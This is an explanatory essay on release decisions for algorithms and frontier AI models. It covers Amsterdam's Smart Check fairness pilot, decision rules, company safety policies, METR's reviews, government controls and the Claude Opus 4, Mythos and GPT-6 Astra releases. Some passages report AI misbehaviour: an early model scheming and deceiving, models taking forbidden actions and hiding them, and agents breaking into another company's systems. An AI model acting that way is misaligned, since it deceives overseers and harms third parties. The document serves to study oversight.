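All four measures come from the same decisions, but the first three show a bias against non-Dutch applicants and the last shows a bias against Dutch ones. The results differ because investigators considered a different share of each group's applications worth examining, which works out at about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. The city admitted that these judgements were subjective. When the underlying rates differ, narrowing the gap on one measure can widen it on another.

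The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be victims of a mistake, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Data scientists reweighted the training data, and most of the gap disappeared. But the gap on the last measure grew, and so did the model's bias against parents, which the city had not tested for.

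Encouraged by the repaired model, the city used it on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias now ran the other way. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. In internal tests the model had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but in the pilot it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigating.

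The test and the pilot used the same fairness measure, but on different applicants and in different conditions. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off for flagging an application was too low for ordinary use. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but it is harder to explain why the bias reversed.

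Some of the apparent bias may have been due to chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap at least that large would occur about 16% of the time with an unbiased model. If it had wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, such a gap would occur only about 3% of the time. The same 22% relative difference can be weak or fairly strong evidence of bias, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged.

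The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city-hosted website, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' figures deserve more weight because it published its data and code. But the city ran the analyses behind those figures itself, for privacy reasons, and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Comparing the model with caseworkers was also difficult because the model had completely replaced their screening during the pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports.

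The *Researchworthiness* entry in the city's public Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, but it still contains the pre-pilot claims that the model was fairer and more effective than staff. Anyone who read only this entry would miss the most important evidence.

In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. By the city's estimate the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, compared with projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Screening went back to caseworkers. In the city's earlier analysis, they had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the pilot had shown a bias against, so stopping the project did not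 remove that bias.

### Choosing a rule

The simplest rule is to follow the most alarming finding. This rule would have stopped the GPT-4o update and ended Smart Check in March 2022, before Smart Check led to an investigation of any applicant.

The rule also stops many good systems. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If all five had been acceptable, the rule would have blocked two of them on average, because testers in the invented example above feel uneasy about 40% of acceptable updates. In Amsterdam, the project manager doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. If the council would have objected as strongly to a fair model as to a biased one, its objection could not help the city tell which kind it had. Blocking a fair model would also have left applicants subject to the caseworkers' bias.

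Another rule is to **prefer the most direct measurement**. This works well in the Amsterdam case, because the pilot measured the chosen kind of unfairness among current applicants. With GPT-4o, the result depends on what "direct" means. The user trial was the most realistic test, since it involved real people and conversations, but it measured whether they liked the answers. The testers' impressions came closer to measuring the hazard. A decision-maker using this rule should therefore consider how directly a test measures the hazard before how realistic it is.

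This rule avoids false alarms from distant or indirect evidence, but it can still cause them when the direct measurement comes from a small sample. It can also harm the people in the test. Amsterdam learned of the new bias only after its model had affected real applicants.

The third rule is to **gather more evidence if it could change the decision**. The value of a test is the expected cost of deciding now, minus the expected cost of deciding after the test. As before, P is the probability that the system is unsafe, L is the loss ratio, and withholding an acceptable system costs 1. If m is the chance that the test misses an unsafe system and f is the chance that it wrongly fails an acceptable one, then:

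cost of deciding now = the smaller of P × L and 1 − P

cost after the test = P × m × L + (1 − P) × f

The second line assumes that managers release the system if it passes the test and withhold it if it fails. In the GPT-4o example, P is 0.25 and L is 5, so deciding now has an expected cost of 0.75. A sycophancy test with 10% errors of each kind would lower that to 0.125 + 0.075, or 0.20. Managers should run the test if it costs less than 0.55, which is 55% of the cost of withholding a good update. A few days' delay would probably cost far less. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had already developed such a test in 2022.

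A test with a 40% rate of both false passes and false failures would have been useless, because even a pass would have lowered the odds only from 0.33 to 0.22. That is still above the limit of 0.2, so managers would have held the update back whatever the result. A larger user trial wouldn't have helped either, because it would only have measured the users' approval more precisely.

Smart Check's project manager wanted about 12 more months of testing and refinement. Whether that would have helped depends on the standard the model had to meet. No trial could have made the city certain that the model didn't discriminate, so another year would have been wasted if the city required certainty. But a longer trial could have changed the decision if the model only had to be fairer than caseworkers.

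To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 12.2%, such a trial would need about 3,200 men and 3,200 women, four times as many applications as in the pilot. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes. Each of these smaller groups would need its own sample, so checking them all could take years.

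The city could have reduced the harm from a longer trial by having caseworkers make the real decisions while the model scored the same applications, with its scores hidden from them. Independent experts could then have examined a random sample of all applicants, including people whom neither had flagged. That would have provided the missing comparison with caseworkers, though investigators would still have looked into the finances of the people in the sample.

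## Who decides at frontier AI developers, and what outside reviewers can change

In Amsterdam, a city official stopped Smart Check and the elected council agreed. At the companies that build the most advanced AI models, the chief executive usually makes the final decision, and company policies rarely require anyone outside to agree. Outside reviewers can read some of the evidence and publish an opinion. Their influence depends mainly on when they see the evidence and what they are allowed to publish.

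### From evidence to signature

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It covers four threats: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems that sabotage high-stakes work, and the automation of research. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and some internal ones. The report goes through these steps:

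1. Internal experts collect the test results, describe the safeguards and judge the residual risk from each threat.
2. They judge the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.
3. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.
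5. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the company's directors.

The board and the trust normally receive the report after the decision. Both must approve the decision in advance only if a marginal-risk argument is a major part of the case for going ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose much the same risk. Requiring the extra approval is sensible because a developer could use this argument to justify almost any risk that a competitor is also taking.

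Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, which may be part of the system card.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections. The company can still choose to pause, but it now commits to pausing only in certain competitive situations.

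The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" and a "Critical" capability threshold for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. Staff report the test results and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and accepts any residual risk. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

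Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Once a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, and a corporate governance body has to find it adequate before general release. Google applies the same review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, because such models can be dangerous before release. No single executive has to sign off, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell who could refuse approval.

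These policies state who weighs the evidence but not how much weight each piece gets. None of them gives a loss ratio, a probability of catastrophe that would be low enough, or the number of clean red-team campaigns that would make up for a worrying benchmark result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its assessment of misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) with eight main claims, much like a safety case. The claims and their supporting arguments use terms such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". Readers can follow the argument, but they can't calculate how the claims combine to give a "low" risk.

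Fixed rules may miss new risks or turn out to be overcautious, which is the reason Anthropic gave when it stopped using prespecified tests in 2024. But without a fixed rule, an outsider can check only whether the right people followed the right steps. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, and limits it to procedure.

### METR's review of the February report

In a more demanding kind of review, reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR did this in May 2026 for one part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

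The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests in this area, so the tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems with the survey:

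- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.
- The title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five employees at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but didn't contact those who had given reassuring answers.

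The first problem is the most serious. Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as sixteen who each saw a 1% chance. The survey therefore barely distinguishes between those two situations (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), and more respondents would not have helped.

METR also objected to the reasoning. It argued that a model that can't do all of a researcher's work could still speed up AI progress dramatically by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people choose the direction. It added that Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without giving a reason to expect automation to come later in those fields.

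METR graded the reasoning separately from the conclusion:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Agree |
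| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agree |

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for reasons not in the report. It had run its own tests on the model, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

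The review led to corrections. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five employees it contacted had never answered the question directly. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, so it published an updated review alongside the original. In the update, METR dropped one significant and one minor objection but kept the others, including those about the range of answers and about partial automation.

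METR's review could not have affected the release of Opus 4.6. The model was already available when METR started work on 6 March, and METR sent its final drafts to Anthropic on 27 April. Its most useful evidence, the absence of harm during months of public use, existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, but it did not use it or redact anything.

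### The dispute over research acceleration

Partial automation became the main issue later in the year. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met only if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, automation is a plausible cause of much of that doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if computing power and better algorithms together brought a ninefold gain in a normal year, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain.

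In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress continues at the same pace because something else is slowing it down. The nearest equivalent in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the "Critical" level for self-improvement, is much higher. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

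Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to a cybersecurity blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", while the rating for automated research stayed at "low" but was held with less confidence. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a true factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

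METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so a yes-or-no statement was bound to mislead. Suppose the private estimate meant a 40% chance that the true factor was above 2. By the same reasoning as the rule for release, Anthropic should have acted as if it had crossed the threshold if it considered a missed crossing more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which is a low ratio for an early warning. Readers could not make this judgement because the public statement left out the uncertainty.

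METR published a broader study on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The main estimates compare recent progress with an earlier period, March 2024 to October 2025 for METR's overall judgement:

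| Estimate | Rate of progress, where 1 is the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Trend in Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9 (95% range 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1–2.9 |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

The evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not apply to more complex work. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason to distrust staff surveys like the one in February.

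Readers can't check the overall judgement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic says in the report that it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, since publishing methods for faster AI research could make the problem worse. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could describe where evidence was missing, but it told readers they would have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

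On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. An earlier version had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the company, but Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models.

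*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, gives Anthropic's uncertain assessment that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The difference matters because the policy requires Anthropic to get a full external review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. As worded, this requirement depends on a model crossing the threshold, so a determination about the company as a whole may not trigger it.

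Crossing the threshold doesn't stop a release either. Anthropic has promised that in this situation it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

### Access without a veto

METR's arrangement with Anthropic changed during the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version, and the company could still veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

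Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The consulting firm Accenture will also place evaluators in the company. Anthropic says each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

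This kind of access makes a review better informed, but the November redactions limited how METR could use it. Even if a company can't block a report, it can remove the evidence that would make the report persuasive. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

Evaluators depend on a developer's employees to explain what they are seeing, and this communication can become a source of conflict, as it did at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), the company said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and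 accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. Whichever account is right, staff who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less.

### What governments can require

Governments are the only outsiders that can overrule a developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety chapter asks signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mostly on what a model can do, and to explain which tiers they consider acceptable. They may go ahead with a model only if its risks fall within the acceptable tiers. Otherwise they have to reduce the risks and assess them again.

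The developer therefore sets the standard and applies it, but has to justify both to the EU's AI Office, which receives a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The chapter also calls for independent evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to one already found safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Signatories must state whether outside parties, including governments, influence their decisions to proceed. The developer makes the first decision under the Code, but the European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled under the AI Act.

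In the United States, the government has intervened more directly but with less clear rules. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give federal agencies access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

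A government that can stop a release has a veto, regardless of the order's wording. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published criteria, a developer can't know which evidence would satisfy the officials, and the public can't tell whether a failed safety test or something else caused a delay.

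Congress is considering giving the government clearer powers to block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would each grant such powers and set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

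### A veto or advice only

One argument for giving reviewers a veto is that a chief executive may use a lower loss ratio than the public would, because the company bears the losses from a delay while other people bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Advice doesn't change these incentives. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that the August report several times concedes objections like his own and then reaches the same conclusions anyway. A reviewer with a veto could insist that the developer act on the objections it concedes.

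Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't restrain Anthropic because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. He also considers METR too small and too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

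These last criticisms also count against a veto. If METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to give reliable advice, it should not decide which models everyone else may use. Evaluation is a young science, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports widespread questions about its methods and independence. Nobody has published how often an evaluator like METR would miss an unsafe model or object to an acceptable one.

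A veto is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the delays it causes. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 proposed releases are unsafe, and a reviewer would block 60% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the acceptable ones. The veto would stop 30 unsafe releases and delay 95 acceptable ones, so it would be worthwhile if an unsafe release was more than about 3.2 times as bad as a needless delay. But a developer that fears a veto may show the reviewer less. If the reviewer then caught only 10% of the unsafe releases, the veto would stop five and still delay 95 acceptable ones, so an unsafe release would have to be more than 19 times as bad as a needless delay.

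A catastrophe could easily exceed either ratio, but the ratio required depends heavily on how rare unsafe releases are. If only 1 in 10,000 were unsafe, even the better-informed reviewer's veto would need a loss ratio of about 1,700. The calculation also assumes that the company would obey the veto, and a company that grants one voluntarily can withdraw it the first time a reviewer uses it. A lasting veto needs a law that also guarantees the reviewer's access, and a public body is better suited to hold it than a non-profit that the developer has invited in. The regulator that ordered Waymo off California's freeways has this kind of power.

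METR's record in 2026 suggests that a veto over conclusions about risk would have changed little. In both of its reviews of automated research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, so it would have had no reason to block anything. A veto over the quality of the evidence could have had more effect, because METR found the February case inadequate and said it would probably have asked for much more information if it had not had outside evidence. If METR had been able to withhold approval until the evidence improved, it could have made Anthropic repeat the survey with a usable range of answers.

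External review could provide much of this benefit without a veto if it came before executives approved the report. Under Anthropic's policy, a formal external reviewer receives the Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and has 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually made their decision. Anthropic intends to work toward finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this. Even then, the two executives could already have approved it. Moving the review ahead of their approval would add about a month to a report that appears every three to six months, which seems worthwhile. Reviewing individual releases before approval would be harder because they come more often, unless evaluators inside the company had already followed the model through training.

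An early review would have more effect if the decision-maker had to answer each objection in writing and unresolved objections went to the board. The reviewer still couldn't block a release, but the chief executive could no longer overrule a reviewer quietly. Redactions would weaken this arrangement, because the public would learn very little from a published answer to a redacted objection. The developer could reduce this problem by giving the unredacted exchange to the trust, which already has the power to request an external review and approve the reviewer.

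The city could use the same procedure for its benefits assistant. The auditor and the third red team would send their findings to the council before the head of the benefits office signed, and the head would have to answer them in writing. If the head wanted to release the second-language service, the answer would have to explain why a failure that testers could reproduce was acceptable, and the council could refuse the release.

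## Three frontier release decisions, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about their decisions on Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) to show how they handled conflicting evidence. Most of the information comes from system cards, in which developers report a model's tests and safeguards. The companies publish these cards to explain decisions they have already made, so the reasons given may not be the ones that mattered most to the executives.

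### Claude Opus 4: a danger that tests could not rule out

In 2025 Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that could give enough help with developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which combined tighter security with stronger protection against misuse. Anthropic had released an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards.

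According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7 on tasks about acquiring viruses, and its behaviour in expert red-team sessions was more worrying. Several outside red teams reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic tested versions from several stages of training, including some without safety training, and gave executives every version's scores.

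These results didn't settle whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic concluded that it could not "clearly rule out" the danger and applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a provisional precaution. It did rule out the need for ASL-4, and it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Requiring evidence of safety before omitting a precaution makes sense when the precaution itself does little harm. Unneeded safeguards cost money and block some legitimate questions, but that is a much smaller loss than cancelling a release. Suppose that omitting necessary safeguards is 50 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones. The company should then add them whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Few tests could lower the chance that far for a model that outside experts found so different. The figure of 50 is invented, because Anthropic's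 account of the decision contains neither a loss ratio nor a probability.

The card also shows why results need sorting by hazard. On tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell only from 1.57% to 1.24% with the new safeguards, a change within the margins of error. That rate included hate speech, fraud and other hazards that the safeguards did not target. But when Anthropic reran the biology prompts, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer. The prompts were simple, so this is weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform against a determined attacker.

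### Apollo's advice against the early version

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4 (Fortune, 2025). Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived at very high rates when deception would help it reach a goal, and advised against using it even inside the company. But Apollo thought the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way (*Notes on Claude 4 System Card*).

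Anthropic replied that it had seen much the same behaviour. It blamed the results largely, but not entirely, on the early version's excessive willingness to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, a fault Anthropic had not yet fixed.

Apollo's advice and Anthropic's release therefore concerned different versions and don't strictly contradict each other. But "not entirely" means that some of the deception was still unexplained. A fault this obvious can also hide subtler ones, because testers keep running into it and learn little about what else might be wrong.

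The natural way to check the repair was to have Apollo repeat its tests on the new model. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* includes a complaint that Anthropic did not bring Apollo back to do so. Anthropic assessed the final model itself, so the evidence that the repair had worked came from the company that wanted to release it.

A second round would have been unusually informative because the early version could have served as a reference model with a known fault. If Apollo's tests detected scheming in 95% of models like the early version and in 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result on the final model would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.9, or 0.056, cutting the odds that the fault remained by a factor of 18. Apollo later tested GPT-6 Astra in three days, so the delay could have been short.

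### Claude Mythos Preview: a limit that the policy did not require

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive cybersecurity, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

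Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that this decision does not stem from the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In its risk assessment under that policy, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but none of the policy's four threats covers a user who wants help breaking into computers. Anthropic expected the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons to stay low even with a general release.

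So Anthropic restricted the model based on a separate judgement about hacking. This shows that a company can act on a hazard its policy leaves out, but doing so makes the decision hard to check. In its account, Anthropic doesn't state how much hacking ability would be too much, how it chose the partners, or what would have to change before it lifted the limit. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have restricted a slightly weaker model.

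Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by essentially all available measures, yet rated its misalignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier models. Both can be true because risk depends on how much harm each bad action does as well as how often it happens. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected harm rises by 50%.

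Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of an early version before staff began using it widely, its first review of this kind. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. A day of testing is weak evidence about rare behaviour. Anthropic later reported that its models had, in rare cases, taken clearly forbidden actions and, even more rarely, seemed to hide what they had done.

Late in the evaluation, the company also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and trust its monitoring too much. It acknowledged relying more on subjective judgement because the model had reached the top of many objective tests. It was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. The overall rating nevertheless remained "low".

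Anthropic redacted parts of its separate report on the model's misalignment risk. It let technical staff read the full text, and promised to give some external reviewers access and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company published its analysis of the model's risks later than its policy required.

### What changed by June

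Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement about Mythos Preview. Anthropic had trained a new model, its most capable yet, and released it in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to trusted partners.

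Anthropic based the release on the strength of its safeguards, not on a finding that the hacking ability was harmless. When automatic classifiers detect a request involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model to copy this one's abilities), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company as saying that months of work had made the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". On average, they activate in fewer than 5% of sessions.

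That percentage measures how often the safeguards inconvenience users, but not how well they stop attackers. Suppose attackers account for 100 of every million sessions and the safeguards activate in 50,000. If the safeguards catch every attacker, 49,900 other sessions also get answers from the weaker model. If they miss half the attackers, they still activate in about 5% of sessions. To judge whether the safeguards are robust enough, a reader needs to know what share of dangerous requests gets through and what share the company considers acceptable.

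TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had also expanded restricted access to Mythos from a small group of partners to several hundred organisations. Each new partner adds another place where someone could steal or misuse an account. If each organisation independently had a 0.1% chance of such a breach per year, the annual chance of at least one would be about 1% with ten partners and 26% with 300.

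Anthropic's judgement did not settle the matter for long, because the Commerce Department's withdrawal order followed three days after the launch.

### GPT-6 Astra: 27 days from warning to release

OpenAI's decision began when AI agents running a hacking test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by restricting work in its research clusters. It was tightening those controls when results for Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the incident, raised a separate concern.

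| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework, and pauses internal work on Astra that doesn't meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | Confirms the Critical rating and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
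| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra with its advanced hacking functions restricted |

OpenAI published its first warning, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one day after reaching its conclusion. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of hacking risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government.

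It isn't clear what caused the training pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face break-in and the early results for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused for two weeks in response to the break-in, to harden its training infrastructure. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. If the break-in was the main cause, the pause is good evidence that OpenAI reacts to incidents, but weaker evidence that a worrying test result alone can stop its training runs.

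The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark of software exploits, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws had appeared in its training data, so it built another test from flaws disclosed later. Astra also found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and built working attacks, while OpenAI's experts supervised but did not guide it.

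Irregular, an outside security laboratory, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the laboratory's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its attacks succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI was right not to use this result to argue for a lower rating, because a demonstrated success is much better evidence of what a model can do than another team's failure to produce one.

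The rating led OpenAI to restrict the dangerous function instead of withholding the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a test exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted security professionals. OpenAI also released the model gradually, starting with vetted Daybreak participants, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to frustrated users and promised wider access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

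### The evidence for and against Astra

OpenAI had much more specific warnings than it did before the GPT-4o update. The card contains both large improvements and a serious deterioration:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
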